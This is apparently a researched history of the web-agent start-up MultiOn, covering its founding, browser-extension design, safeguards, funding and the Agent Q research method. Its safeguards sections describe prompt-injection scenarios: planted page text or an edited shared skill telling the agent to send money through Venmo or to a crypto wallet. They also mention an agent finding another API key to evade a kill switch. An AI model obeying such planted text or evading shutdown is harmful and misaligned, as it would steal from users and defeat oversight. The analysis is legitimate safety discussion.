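# MultiOn: the founding and early history of Div Garg's web-agent company

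## From Stanford research to a start-up, 2021 to early 2023

Div Garg, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, and Omar Shaya, a student at Stanford's business school, founded MultiOn around January 2023. The start-up's product was a personal AI agent that carried out typed requests, such as ordering dinner or sending a calendar invitation, by clicking and typing on websites for the user. Around the turn of 2025, Garg moved on to a new company, AGI, Inc. Most of what is on record about MultiOn's first months comes from the two founders, who gave several accounts that do not always agree.

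### What a web agent does

A language model is an AI model that has learned to predict how a text continues. A good enough model will continue a question with an answer, or a request with a plan, but it cannot click on anything by itself. A web agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal, given in ordinary language, by reading and operating websites. The examples in *Building AI Browser Agents*, an online course Garg later taught with Naman Garg, include summarizing a page, filling out a form and signing up for a newsletter.

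The program can read a page through its document object model, or DOM, the browser's internal tree of the page's text, buttons, fields and links. Software can find a "Buy now" button in that tree and press it without a mouse. The trees of modern sites are huge and untidy, so the program usually has to shorten them before the model can use them. Some later builders preferred screenshots. Devi Parikh, co-founder of the web-agent company Yutori, argued in TWIML AI's *Proactive Agents for the Web with Devi Parikh* (2025) that the DOM is brittle and that models working from screenshots cope better with complicated pages.

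Either way, the agent runs in a loop. The program reads the page and sends the model the goal, the state of the page and usually a record of the steps so far. The model returns an action, such as clicking the search button. The program carries out the action and reads the updated page. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the user steps in.

This is hard because the tasks are long. An agent that picks the right action 95 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a twenty-step task only about 36 percent of the time.

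### Imitation, Minecraft and prototypes that went nowhere

Garg had met the same difficulty in his research. He worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and on imitation learning, in which it copies the recorded behaviour of an expert. The simplest kind of imitation learning trains the agent to repeat what the expert did in each recorded situation. Small errors then compound, because one wrong move puts the agent in a situation the expert never faced. A more robust approach is to infer the reward the expert was pursuing and train the agent to pursue it too, but many such methods trained two models against each other and were unstable.

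*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses only one function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward of taking action a in situation s. This function determines both the agent's behaviour and the reward. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), and the reward is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where V(s′) is the value of the next situation and γ discounts the future. On Atari video games, the method did three to seven times better than earlier methods with about a third of the practice. In tests where the agent could not practise at all, the method beat the earlier ones with a single demonstration.

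Garg's team also entered the method in a Minecraft contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Agents had to find a cave, build a waterfall, pen animals and build a house, and human judges compared videos of the attempts. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the organizers' report, which Garg co-signed, ranks his team second of ten, with an average score of 0.61 against the winner's 0.67. Garg's homepage, last updated around January 2024, announced this as "#1 place", but the awards list further down the page explains that he was first among entries using only human recordings and second overall. The report mentions no prize for that category. It also says that even the best entries fell far short of people at finding a cave.

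*LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) came closer to what MultiOn would attempt, because its agent took its goal from a sentence. One part of the system took an instruction such as "pull the handle and move black mug right" and selected a code from a small codebook it had learned. A second part used the code and the scene, but not the sentence, to select the movements. After a fixed number of steps, the first part selected a code again. The codes had no preset meanings, yet one came to stand for closing a drawer. On long instructions that combined several tasks, the system did nearly twice as well as a similar model without codes. Garg and his co-authors called the codes skills, a word MultiOn later used for short, reusable instructions in ordinary language.

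Garg also worked in industry while publishing papers. His homepage lists internships in Uber's self-driving unit in 2018, at Google working on computer vision for augmented-reality devices in 2019, and in Apple's Special Projects Group under the researcher Ian Goodfellow from March to September 2020. MultiOn's launch announcement of January 2024 adds Nvidia and an unnamed robotics start-up. The dates for those two jobs come from a weak source, a draft Wikipedia article titled *Divyansh Garg* that a reviewer rejected in May 2025 for inadequate citations. According to the draft, Garg was at Nvidia from June to September 2021 and at Collaborative Robotics, as first engineering hire and AI lead, from 2022 to 2023.

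In early 2024 the technology newsletter Cerebral Valley asked Garg what Uber and Google had taught him. He said none of the prototypes he worked on had become a real product, either because the company dropped them or because the technology was not ready for real-world use. He had asked himself why Uber's autonomous systems and Google's hardware projects failed, and concluded that the foundation had to be right before anything else. He also repeated a saying that 90 percent of AI systems never reach production, without giving a source.

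### CS25: Transformers United

Garg was also teaching during these years. CS25: Transformers United was a Stanford seminar on the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. KDnuggets (2022), a data-science site, names the instructors as Garg, Chetanya Rastogi and Advay Pal, with Chris Manning as faculty adviser. The three instructors say in the recorded opening lecture that they created the class together, though Garg later called it "a class I created" without mentioning the other two. Stanford's schedule for the first edition runs from 20 September to 29 November, and the instructors give the year as 2021 in the lecture.

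Most weeks a researcher came in to explain current work. The first speakers included Mark Chen of OpenAI on GPT-3, Geoffrey Hinton on vision and Chris Olah of Anthropic on looking inside neural networks. One October session covered transformers in reinforcement learning. Its reading list included the Decision Transformer, which handles a record of situations and actions much as a language model handles text. LISA beat a version of that model a few months later.

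The second edition ran from 10 January to 14 March, and Andrej Karpathy gave the first lecture. Stanford's schedule doesn't give the year, but the reading for 17 January includes ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, so this was early 2023. A third edition followed that autumn, and the instructors taught a November session that covered autonomous agents, according to Stanford's schedule. Stanford (2024) lists Garg with Steven Feng, Emily Bunnapradist and Seonghee Lee for the opening lecture of spring 2024. He returned as a guest speaker a year later, according to Stanford's *CS25*.

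By 2024 the course was worth one unit and graded pass/fail, with attendance as the only homework, and anyone could sit in or watch the livestream. According to the course page, the recordings had around a million views, the figure Garg uses in his biographies. Karpathy's lecture had more than 500,000 of them.

### Omar Shaya and the founding dates

Shaya's background was in product. According to MultiOn's announcement, he moved from Damascus to Berlin, London and Palo Alto, and led teams on consumer AI products at Microsoft and then at Meta, where he learned about ranking and personalization for Instagram and Facebook. The announcement also says he went to business school with the goal of starting a personal-agent company. In the Cerebral Valley interview, Garg claims to have worked on personalization at Instagram, but his homepage lists no such job. Most likely, Shaya's experience was mistakenly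 attributed to Garg during editing.

Accounts of the founding differ by up to a year, depending on whose early work they include. Krishnan (2024), in *Amazon Alexa Fund portfolio company MultiOn aims to be a personal assistant*, dates the idea to March 2022, when Shaya was at Stanford. Shaya began working on it in July 2022 and met Garg shortly afterwards, and the pair made a first limited launch of a browser extension in January 2023. This profile comes from an investor and relies on Shaya for the early period.

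Garg gives a later date. "We started in January 2023", he told Cerebral Valley. But in July 2023, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The AI Copilot Revolution with Div Garg of MULTI·ON*, he told the host, Nathan Labenz, that he "initially started working on this back in February". He gave the February date closer to the events, though only in passing, in a story about a Stanford professor who saw the prototype and said Garg had invented Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. If Garg really began in February, the January launch in Amazon's profile is wrong, or was of something Shaya had built without him. January fits both founders' later accounts, but it also puts MultiOn slightly further ahead of its rivals. It seems safe to say that Shaya was pursuing the idea during 2022 and that Garg's prototype dates from the first weeks of 2023.

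Neither founder has said enough to establish how they met. Garg says Shaya was the only business-school student in CS25. MultiOn's announcement says the two met "in a Stanford AI class in 2022", and Amazon's profile also suggests the second half of that year. But CS25 did not run in 2022. Its first edition ended in November 2021 and its second began on 10 January 2023. If Shaya took the first, they met about eight months before he started on the project, and both the announcement and the profile have the year wrong. If he took the second, they founded a company and launched a product within three weeks of the opening lecture. They may also have met some other way in 2022, and the story was later simplified to the class.

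Sources also disagree about Garg's standing at Stanford. Labenz introduced him in July 2023 as on leave from his doctorate, and his homepage said the same in 2024. MultiOn's announcement and the Cerebral Valley interview, both from early 2024, say he dropped out, as does his 2025 speaker biography for CS25. A later profile, Matchmaker.fm's *Div Garg*, again describes him as "on leave". He probably stopped working on the degree in 2023 without formally giving up his place, and some accounts may say "dropped out" because it makes a better founder's story.

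### The first prototype and the two names

Garg built the prototype on evenings and weekends. According to MultiOn's announcement, he was also lecturing at Stanford and working at the robotics start-up, and wanted software to take over the repetitive parts of his day. ChatGPT was only weeks old. Garg told Cerebral Valley that OpenAI did not yet have an API (an interface for requests from other programs) for GPT, and that he got by with "basically hacking ChatGPT". OpenAI had in fact offered an API for its GPT-3 models since 2020, but the model behind ChatGPT was not available through it until March 2023. Garg did not describe his workaround, but presumably his software sent its questions through the chat service meant for human users and read the answers back.

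Then he posted it on Twitter, where he says it drew a million views "almost immediately". No independent count confirms this, and Cerebral Valley, in its own introduction, dates the viral moment to late 2023, when demonstrations showed the agent booking flights and ordering food. But people had noticed well before then. Garg's homepage lists two talks on autonomous agents in April 2023, one to Stanford's natural-language group and one in a webinar for users of LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models.

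The name MultiOn came from physics, in which Garg had won a silver medal at the 2016 International Olympiad. He told Labenz that it refers to a hypothetical quantum particle that is everywhere at once, and that its ending comes from words like muon. Labenz had thought it meant an assistant that is always on, and Garg was happy for people to read it that way.

MultiOn's legal name was The AGI Company, Inc., after artificial general intelligence, the hoped-for AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Garg had looked the name up online, was surprised to find that nobody had taken it, and thought it was funny. In July 2023 he was not using the name and said it might one day suit a nonprofit. His next company has a similar name, AGI, Inc.

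### Was MultiOn the first agent?

Garg also told Cerebral Valley that MultiOn was "literally the first agent, before 'agent' was even a term". He was wrong about the term, which researchers had used for decades. It was in the name of the Minecraft contest he entered in 2021, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks.

Earlier systems contradict the rest of Garg's claim. In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web, following links and collecting quotations in a text-only browser. It could look things up but not order or book anything. Adept, a start-up that announced its plans in spring 2022, came much closer to what MultiOn did. That September it demonstrated ACT-1, a model that took typed requests and carried them out on ordinary websites through a Chrome extension, nearly the same way MultiOn worked. Adept's work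 also contradicts Garg's related claim to have started "earlier than any other agent startup". Adept showed videos and opened a waiting list, but did not offer ACT-1 for the public to install.

MultiOn's method also had a precedent in ReAct, a paper that researchers at Princeton and Google released in October 2022. ReAct had a language model alternate between writing out its reasoning and taking an action, and tested this on a simulated shopping site among other tasks. When Labenz suggested in July 2023 that MultiOn was at its core a ReAct loop, Garg agreed: "on a high level, that's very correct." In January 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg*, Labenz brought up an even earlier OpenAI attempt at a web agent, which learned by trial and error and succeeded so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. Garg did not dispute that it came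 first, but said it had lacked a pretrained language model to start from.

Garg's claim to have come first is stronger against the projects people usually remember from 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI. These open-source programs, which had GPT-4 set itself tasks and work through them, appeared that spring, after MultiOn's prototype on either of the dates Garg gives. The 2025 speaker biography at Stanford describes MultiOn as "the first AI agent startup" whose agents could use computers, while Matchmaker.fm describes it as "one of the first AI browser agents". Only the second description is right, because Adept came earlier.

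## The browser assistant of 2023 and how it worked

People could install MultiOn's agent, whereas Adept had only shown its agent in videos. By July 2023 the extension was in the Chrome Web Store, but only members of a closed beta could use it.

### A personal agent for everyone

The founders pitched an assistant for ordinary people. Krishnan wrote in Amazon's profile that personal assistants had mostly been for the rich and powerful, and that Shaya wanted to "democratize access to help". In Reuters' *Insight* (2023), an article on the race to build agents, Garg hoped for a "personal AI friend" that might become Jarvis, the AI butler of the *Iron Man* films. Reuters reported that Garg's agent could order a burger through DoorDash, and that the industry was still far from building Jarvis.

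Early users tried it on small errands. *Meet the Next Gen of AI Agents that Automates Tasks Autonomously*, a Spark AI newsletter from about June 2023, describes using it to send a tweet, message a friend on Facebook, ask a wedding venue about prices and schedule a car wash. The newsletter is enthusiastic and mentions no failures. Garg described the product's limits in his July interview with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution. He said MultiOn could book a flight to Venice on a given date but was far from planning a week in Italy, because GPT-4 could not yet reason through twenty or more steps. The same request, repeated ten times, might also produce slightly different behaviour. Garg expected to have the product ready for non-technical people within three months, but it was still in private beta six months later.

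Garg gave different reasons at different times for starting with consumers. In July 2023 he said it was safer, because a mistake would harm a private person less than it would harm a company. In early 2024 he told Cerebral Valley that he had wanted to reach every person on the planet and not chase short-term profit, and he called consumer software a "risky market". The July reason seems more practical, because an agent that sometimes went wrong needed forgiving users, and people ordering burgers for fun were more forgiving than a finance department. But Garg never kept strictly to consumers. He expected human executive assistants to be among the first heavy users, and by early 2024 businesses were interested in using MultiOn to send non-disclosure agreements and find job candidates.

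### Why a browser extension

Labenz had tried agents that ran on a company's servers and others built into the operating system. An agent on a remote server starts with a browser that is not signed in to anything, so the user has to hand over passwords or create an access key for each service. An extension works inside the user's own browser, where Gmail, Amazon and GitHub are usually open already. MultiOn's extension also took one click to install. The agent could ask the user to solve a site's anti-bot puzzle, and the user could take over if the agent made a mistake. Garg wanted to train later versions on those corrections.

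Because MultiOn ran as a browser extension, it needed a computer with a browser open. In July 2023 Garg was planning a cloud version that would order a burger and then send a notification to the user's phone. He said the company had "cracked" the login problem but would not explain how. Back on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2024, he said he could already use his LinkedIn account through MultiOn from his phone without the system storing his password, but again would not explain the method. Labenz said in the same conversation that extensions are not always a stable base to build on. MultiOn's release notes for the extension support his point, listing repeated fixes for crashes and sign-in problems.

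The extension worked through the user's logged-in accounts, which made it convenient but also dangerous. LangChain's documentation for *MultionToolkit*, a connector between the two products, includes a security note that the tool gives an agent access to the user's browser. Anyone who misled the agent could therefore act through the user's accounts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* that text planted on web pages could mislead MultiOn, and they considered the signed-in extension an ideal target.

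The extension's access to users' accounts also complicated training, because a recording of a user's corrections in Gmail contains the user's mail. By January 2024 Garg was saying that MultiOn would not train directly on users' signed-in accounts and would rely mostly on public data, paid testers and volunteers. That was the responsible decision, but it meant giving up part of the advantage he had claimed for the extension six months earlier.

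### From web page to click

In July 2023, Garg agreed that MultiOn was essentially a ReAct loop and described its three modules. The first described the page, the second, called the planner, decided what to do, and the third carried out the decision. At first only the planner was a language model. The other two were mostly hand-written rules, which the company was starting to replace with models.

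The first module condensed the DOM into a compact text and gave the page's elements identifying labels. A large page might be reduced to a few lines, one of which recorded that element 15 was a button marked "Invite". Garg was also moving towards a model that would combine the DOM with a screenshot. Its output would still be text, partly so that the developers could read what the planner had received. The labels were also useful with screenshots. Garg explained in January 2024 that a model can tell from a picture that it should press the shopping cart, but then has to work out exactly where the cart is on the screen. With labels, it only has to choose an element.

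The planner, which was mainly GPT-4, received this description along with the user's request and returned the next step. Garg had tried Anthropic's Claude and some open models and found GPT-4 the best at long-range planning. The company was also beginning to train its own model.

MultiOn's system wrote the planner's decision as commands in a restricted language, the action grammar, rather than as ordinary program code. A model that writes JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, can do almost anything the page permits, including things nobody expected. With the grammar, software could check each command before it ran in the browser. In such a language, "click" might have to be followed by the label of an existing element, so the checker would reject "click" followed by a paragraph of text. The system then compiled the approved command into browser events, much like those from a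 person's mouse. Garg said that the grammar also worked better than code on unfamiliar websites, but gave no figures.

Programs such as AutoGPT tended to wander away from the original request after a mistake and not return to it. Garg had a simpler remedy for this drift, an instruction in MultiOn's prompt never to give up and to get as close as possible to what the user had asked for. He thought this helped a lot, again without a measurement. The instruction could plausibly keep an agent on course, but it could also lead the agent to order the wrong size of shoe when the right one is sold out and the user would rather it had stopped.

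The system also had to detect when it had finished a task. In the running version, the agent's own model predicted whether the task was complete. Garg was experimenting with a critic, a separate model that would compare the agent's actions with the user's request, and he said he had found this approach "pretty reliable in practice". Labenz was less sure. A confirmation code shows that the agent booked a flight, but not that it booked the right one. He had asked MultiOn for the URLs of his three most popular LinkedIn posts. The agent reached his feed but never returned any URLs, and he could not tell whether it had classified the task as complete.

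Later research supports Labenz's caution. In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built an automatic judge for web tasks that agreed with people about 85 percent of the time, substantially more often than existing methods did. An experimental critic in 2023 probably did worse than this judge.

### Notes and skills

In July 2023, MultiOn's memory was a text box where users could write down their address, a preference for window seats, or a standing instruction to add a Zoom link to every calendar invitation. The system stored these notes as embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find the passages relevant to a request. Garg said people could even keep passwords and credit card numbers there, and guaranteed that everything stayed on the user's side. But if the system put a note into a prompt for GPT-4, it had to send that note to OpenAI's servers. MultiOn was still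 building a second kind of memory, which would pick up a user's address or tastes from earlier requests.

Skills were instructions in ordinary language, each about the length of a note card. They described how to do a kind of task or how to behave, for instance like a recruiter on LinkedIn. Labenz compared them with Voyager, an Nvidia project from earlier that year in which an agent playing Minecraft saved successful routines as code and reused them. He was surprised that MultiOn's skills were so general. GPT-4 could already identify searching a travel site as the way to book a flight, but it failed on the details of the pages.

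Garg compared a skill to a teacher correcting a student, for example by telling them to click to open a menu instead of typing in it. Anyone could write such advice, and fix it when a website changed, without knowing how to program. But the agent had to work out every click again each time. Garg hoped to have a model turn each skill into commands and store them for reuse, so that "follow this person on Twitter" would become a single function. He also wanted a public directory from which the agent would choose the best skill for each site. Both were still plans in July 2023. In January 2024, he estimated that he was about a month from launching a Voyager-like library.

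### Adding a colleague on GitHub

On the morning of the July interview, Labenz was on the phone with a teammate who needed access to a code repository on GitHub. Labenz asked for his username, opened a new tab and told MultiOn to go to the repository and add him. Labenz was already signed in, so he did not have to create an access key first.

Garg's description suggests that the first module reduced the GitHub page to text, the planner picked out the link to the team page, and the system wrote a click command, checked it and carried it out. It would then have read the new page and repeated these steps. Labenz could watch this on the screen and read an explanation of each move in a small chat window. The agent reached the team page, opened the form for adding a collaborator, searched for the username and found the right person.

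The agent got stuck there because the invite button would not work until someone clicked the man's name in the search results, which the agent failed to do. Labenz clicked the name himself. On its next pass, the agent read the page again, with the button now available, and continued the task. Nobody had to restart it or explain what had changed, because it worked from the current page rather than a fixed script.

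The checks in the system would have been little help here. The agent's commands were presumably well formed. A critic might have detected that no invitation had gone out, but it would still have had to identify the missing click. A skill could have supplied that click with a one-sentence instruction to select the person before pressing "Invite". A recording of what Labenz did could have supplied it too, but MultiOn was still building its recording mode, so the next user with the same problem would also have had to step in. Labenz could step in only because he was watching, and an agent working alone in the cloud would have stalled.

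### Safeguards

Shaya told Krishnan that MultiOn was releasing its product carefully because its AI took actions and did not just generate text. The company blocked banking websites and others it considered risky. It also kept the beta small while it looked for weaknesses, and planned to launch at Stanford in August 2023 before releasing the product more widely.

Asking for confirmation before payment was probably the most useful safeguard against everyday mistakes. In July 2023 Garg described it as something MultiOn could do, and by early 2024 as how the product worked. The agent would fill a cart or go as far as the checkout, show the user what it had chosen, and ask whether to buy it. A user who read the message would notice if the agent had chosen a flight to the wrong city. But Garg said only that the system would "usually" ask, and asking at the checkout is too late if the agent has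 already given private details to the wrong site.

Garg worried most about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a page so that an agent takes it for an instruction. A site might, for example, hide an instruction to send money to a cryptocurrency wallet. By January 2024 MultiOn had built classifiers, models trained to recognize such text, and Garg said that the company had not yet seen a real attack. Its private beta was small, so attackers had little reason to try. He admitted in the same interview that MultiOn had not built many guardrails yet, because "we wanted to make it work first". The company could, however, quickly change the agent's behaviour on a particular site once someone reported a problem.

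Shortly afterwards he told Cerebral Valley that an outside security expert had attacked MultiOn at the company's request and found flaws. Garg did not describe them, but said the team had been building safeguards in response. He kept most of the technology closed partly for safety, he said, because he feared others might use it to build AI viruses or networks of hijacked computers. This secrecy may have slowed malicious imitators, but it also meant outsiders had to take his account of the defences largely on trust.

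### What a well-formed command can hide

In July 2023 Garg also presented the action grammar as a defence against prompt injection. He said that the system's check ensured a command contained nothing malicious. The grammar did offer some protection, because an agent that can only click, type and scroll cannot run a program that a page has hidden in its instructions.

Most of the harm a web agent can do comes from clicking and typing. If the agent types an amount into a payment form and presses "Send", the command has the same form whether the user asked for the payment or a stranger planted the request on the page. To tell the two apart, a checker needs information that isn't in the command: what the user wanted, who is receiving the money and where the instruction came from. Li and colleagues make the same point about card numbers, which an agent should enter at a shop the user has chosen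 and never on a scammer's page.

By January 2024 Garg was describing a further, more direct check. Before the browser carried out the agent's proposed actions, another model, perhaps GPT-4 again, could judge whether they were correct or harmful. That model would lack context unless it also read the page, but then any text an attacker had planted there could influence it too. Comparing the actions with the user's original request partly avoids this problem, though a clever attacker can make unrequested actions look like a necessary part of the task.

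Labenz improvised such a case. A small company could write on its website that the MultiOn agent must send $99 through Venmo, a payment app, before submitting a form, and that MultiOn's own safety standards require this. Garg replied, "I can imagine." The problem outlasted MultiOn's extension. In March 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in Anthropic's Chrome extension for Claude that had let any website insert instructions as if the user had written them.

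### Can the user undo it?

In July 2023, Garg argued that a consumer agent did not have to be perfect. A self-driving car might have to be right 99.999 percent of the time because its mistakes can kill someone, but a web agent was more likely to send the wrong message or buy slightly the wrong thing. Users could return the purchase, cancel the order or apologize. With the riskiest sites blocked, he thought it was better to let people use the product and improve it along the way.

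This argument works well for burgers and books, and Labenz partly agreed with it. He thought society might be too strict in waiting for self-driving cars to become ten times safer than human drivers. But earlier in the conversation he had raised a case that the argument does not cover. If users could edit shared skills, someone could add a line telling the agent to send all of the user's money to a stranger on Venmo. Such payments are hard to undo, and Venmo would have little idea how to handle a customer whose agent had paid by mistake. Garg replied that the beta was closed for this kind of reason, and that MultiOn could protect shared skills or let people change only their own, though neither safeguard was in place at the time.

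The Venmo case also differs from the burger in scale, because one bad skill could reach everyone whose agent picked it up. Garg had warned a few minutes earlier that a general web agent could set off a "very massive chain reaction" that the company might not be able to stop in time. That warning is hard to reconcile with treating consumer mistakes as small and separate. Whether a mistake is reversible depends much more on the action than on whether the customer is a person or a company. A private user's email account, for example, holds plenty of information that nobody can take back once it is out.

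### Kill switches and agents that edit themselves

Labenz also asked about rogue agents. He had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and concluded that it was safe because its abilities were limited, not because anyone had it under control. Garg agreed that the models were not powerful enough yet. He had told Spark AI that he was "not worried about AGI taking over anytime soon (yet)", but he still thought every agent should have a kill switch.

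Garg said that, for the moment, the agent's off switch was its OpenAI budget, because an agent that had spent it could do nothing more. He was half joking, and the money might run out long after the damage was done. He suggested better switches, such as deliberately cutting the agent off from its language model or building a switch into the hardware. MultiOn would need a switch like these if it moved to its own models, since OpenAI could then no longer turn the agent off.

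His other rule was that an agent must never be able to change its own source code. An agent with that ability might evolve in unexpected ways or get around the kill switch. For example, if it lost access to GPT-4, it might find a key for Claude on the internet and keep running. Garg also wanted explicit limits on which websites an agent could reach and what it could do there.

The rule about source code is sensible, but it doesn't cover other ways MultiOn's agent could change. The company planned for the agent to learn from corrections, remember its users' habits and fetch new skills from a public directory, all of which would change what it did without changing its code. The malicious Venmo skill would have passed Garg's test, since the attacker edited only a note in plain English.

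## Growth, funding and the work on reliability in 2024

At the start of 2024, more people were asking for MultiOn's agent than the company could serve. More than 30,000 had joined the waiting list by November 2023, according to Krishnan, whose employer had invested in MultiOn. Early in 2024 Garg told Cerebral Valley that the beta had over 10,000 users, up 400 percent within the month. The newsletter's introduction instead gives 400 percent as the growth in sign-ups. User growth could differ from sign-up growth because MultiOn could quickly add users by admitting people who had signed up long before. Neither figure shows how many people used the agent more than once.

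Garg counted six full-time staff, who worked most weekends and often twelve hours a day. Krishnan mentions a "seven-person team of developers" besides the two founders, which probably includes part-timers. Rafael Rafailov, a Stanford researcher, was also helping. He was first author of the paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training models on comparisons. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills et al., 2024), the company's main research paper, lists Pranav Putta, Edmund Mills, Naman Garg and Sumeet Motwani as MultiOn researchers alongside Div Garg. It lists Rafailov and his co-author Chelsea Finn under Stanford, so Rafailov had apparently not joined the staff by August 2024.

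### How much money MultiOn raised

MultiOn was raising a seed round in July 2023. A Reuters article on agents that month, which Carrier Management (2023) reprinted in full, reported that Adept had raised $415 million and that Inflection AI, another start-up working on a personal assistant, had raised $1.3 billion in a single round, but it mentioned no funding for MultiOn.

In January 2024 MultiOn announced backing led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, with Amazon's Alexa Fund, Samsung Next, Maven Ventures and several individuals, but did not disclose the amount. NeuronFeed, a start-up directory, lists about $5 million in disclosed funding and dates the last reported round, a seed, to April 2024. SignalBase's *Breaking Boundaries* also gives $5 million but calls it a Series A, the larger round that normally follows a seed. The SignalBase article is almost worthless as evidence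 because it describes MultiOn as a developer of parallel computing, apparently from a literal reading of the company's phrase "parallelization for humanity".

The larger funding figures come from MultiOn's side. In website copy preserved in an online portfolio, MultiOn announced $20 million at a $100 million valuation. A biography of Garg in Metacast's *Div Garg, AGI Inc. Founder & CEO on Everyday AGI Agents* (2026) lists a "$30M+ Series A from General Catalyst/Amazon/Samsung".

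The $5 million was probably the seed round. In early 2024 Garg told Cerebral Valley that he was thinking of raising money because MultiOn lacked the computing power to serve 100,000 users, which seems inconsistent with already having $30 million. A bigger round later that year is plausible, and $20 million seems the more likely size, since the company gave that figure along with a valuation while it was still selling the product. The $30 million may be that round plus the seed, rounded up from $25 million. Without confirmation from an investor, the $30 million figure is best treated as a claim from Garg's biography.

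### From assistant to developer tool

According to Krishnan's profile, MultiOn could charge consumers a subscription or offer them a free version that earned commission from shops. Developers would pay for what they used. A developer's program could send a request in plain English through MultiOn's API, and MultiOn's agent would carry it out on a website. The company had already run several hackathons where people built on its technology, and Krishnan gives a price-comparison tool for a travel agent as an example of what they could make.

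In his January 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Garg compared the API to Playwright, which programmers use to script a browser click by click. Such scripts break when a website changes. MultiOn's agent was supposed to work out the clicks itself and, if the developer wanted information, return it in a fixed format. By July, AI Agents Directory (2024) listed remote browser sessions and agents working in parallel among the product's features.

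Developers were attractive customers because they arrive with a definite task and bring their own users, while consumers have to be persuaded to try an agent. The consumer product was also late. Krishnan expected a mobile app in early 2024, but it was still in testing that November. Meanwhile, MultiOn's website had begun to describe the company as "a technology and design group" whose agents would "fully complete tasks in any web environment".

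On 3 June 2024 The Information, a technology news site, asked whether MultiOn might become Amazon's entrant in the race to build agents. It had reported on 22 May that Adept, another agent company, was exploring a sale. At the end of June Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several of his colleagues, and licensed Adept's technology.

In *The Evolution of AI Agents*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution recorded in late November 2024, Garg said MultiOn had been among the first to offer this kind of capability, but nobody had been able to build an application on it because the technology was too early. He was by then working with clients on narrower agents for jobs such as restaurant reservations, travel and scheduling.

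### What a step cost

Every step of a web task means another call to a model, and somebody has to pay for it. In January 2024 Garg put MultiOn's cost at no more than 10 cents a step, and perhaps 2 or 3 cents with its more efficient models. He estimated that a simple task took fewer than 20 steps and a research task perhaps 100. The totals follow directly:

| Length of task | At 10 cents a step | At 2 to 3 cents a step |
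|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | $2 | $0.40 to $0.60 |
| 100 steps | $10 | $2 to $3 |

Using GPT-4 added two dollars to the price of a burger. Garg said that this cost made a consumer product for millions of people almost unthinkable, and it was a large part of why MultiOn moved away from GPT-4. By January the extension ran mostly on open-source models that the company had fine-tuned, or trained further, for its own tasks, though GPT-4 still did some of the planning. The lower figure was mainly the cost of running these models on rented hardware, so it presumably leaves out the cost of training them.

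MultiOn also saved money by keeping its prompts to an average of 5,000 tokens or fewer, since providers charge by the token, the word fragment that models process. Garg had found that too much text distracted the models, so shorter prompts improved the agent's decisions as well as its speed. He wanted the agent to work ten times faster than a person.

By November he was less insistent on speed. If a mistake was easy to reverse, he said, a small model could do the job. For a purchase or a flight, he thought people would wait as long as twenty minutes if the agent got it right.

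### How small errors multiply

The totals above are for attempts, and many attempts fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. The following figures are an illustration of that formula, not measurements of MultiOn:

| Chance of getting each step right | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
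| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that makes an average of one error per hundred steps would fail most 100-step tasks. If each attempt cost $3, each success would cost about $8, not counting anything the agent bought by mistake.

The formula underestimates real agents, which can sometimes recover from mistakes. Even so, it makes Garg's claim to Cerebral Valley that MultiOn had just run for 500 steps "without any issues" look odd. Under the formula, an agent would have to get 99.86 percent of its steps right to have even a 50 percent chance of doing that. More likely, the agent repeated an easy routine or corrected itself along the way, or "issues" meant crashes and not wrong decisions.

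MultiOn had no simple way to measure its agent's reliability, because the websites it tested on kept changing. In January 2024 Garg said that the final test was often a person checking whether the agent could call an Uber or get a burger delivered. Agent Q, a paper the company published with Stanford that August, measured how much one method improved reliability.

### Searching a website

Agent Q builds on a ReAct loop much like the one in MultiOn's extension, with a written plan at the start. On its own, such an agent follows one path through a site and never learns what would have happened if it had clicked other links. Putta and colleagues had the agent explore those links using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go.

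Each point in the tree is a web page together with the agent's actions so far, and each branch is an action it could take next. Go has a fixed list of legal moves, but a web page offers too many possible actions to consider them all, so the language model proposes a handful. A critic, which is the same base model with a different prompt, then ranks them by repeatedly picking the most useful action and removing it from the list until none are left.

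The program chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c√(log N(h) / (1 + N(h′))).

Here h is the current page and history, a is the action, and h′ is the page it leads to. Q is the action's estimated chance of success, N counts visits, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for pages the agent has rarely visited, so the agent eventually tries links it has neglected.

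The agent then continues to the end of the task and receives a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The program works back along the path and updates each action's average, Q, to (QN + R)/(N + 1), where N is now the number of times the agent had already tried that action. For example, if an action had led to success once in four tries, its value would be 0.25, and another success would raise it to 0.4.

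The critic's main purpose is to give the agent some guidance at every step, because a single score of 0 at the end of a long attempt doesn't show which step was wrong. To do this, Agent Q combines the success rate from the search with a score from the critic's ranking.

### Learning from good and bad branches

The search produces many pairs of actions from the same page, one of which did clearly better than the other. DPO trains the model on these pairs. For each action, let r be the probability that the model now gives it, divided by the probability that the old model gave it. With w for the better action and l for the worse, training minimizes

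−log σ(β log r(w) − β log r(l)),

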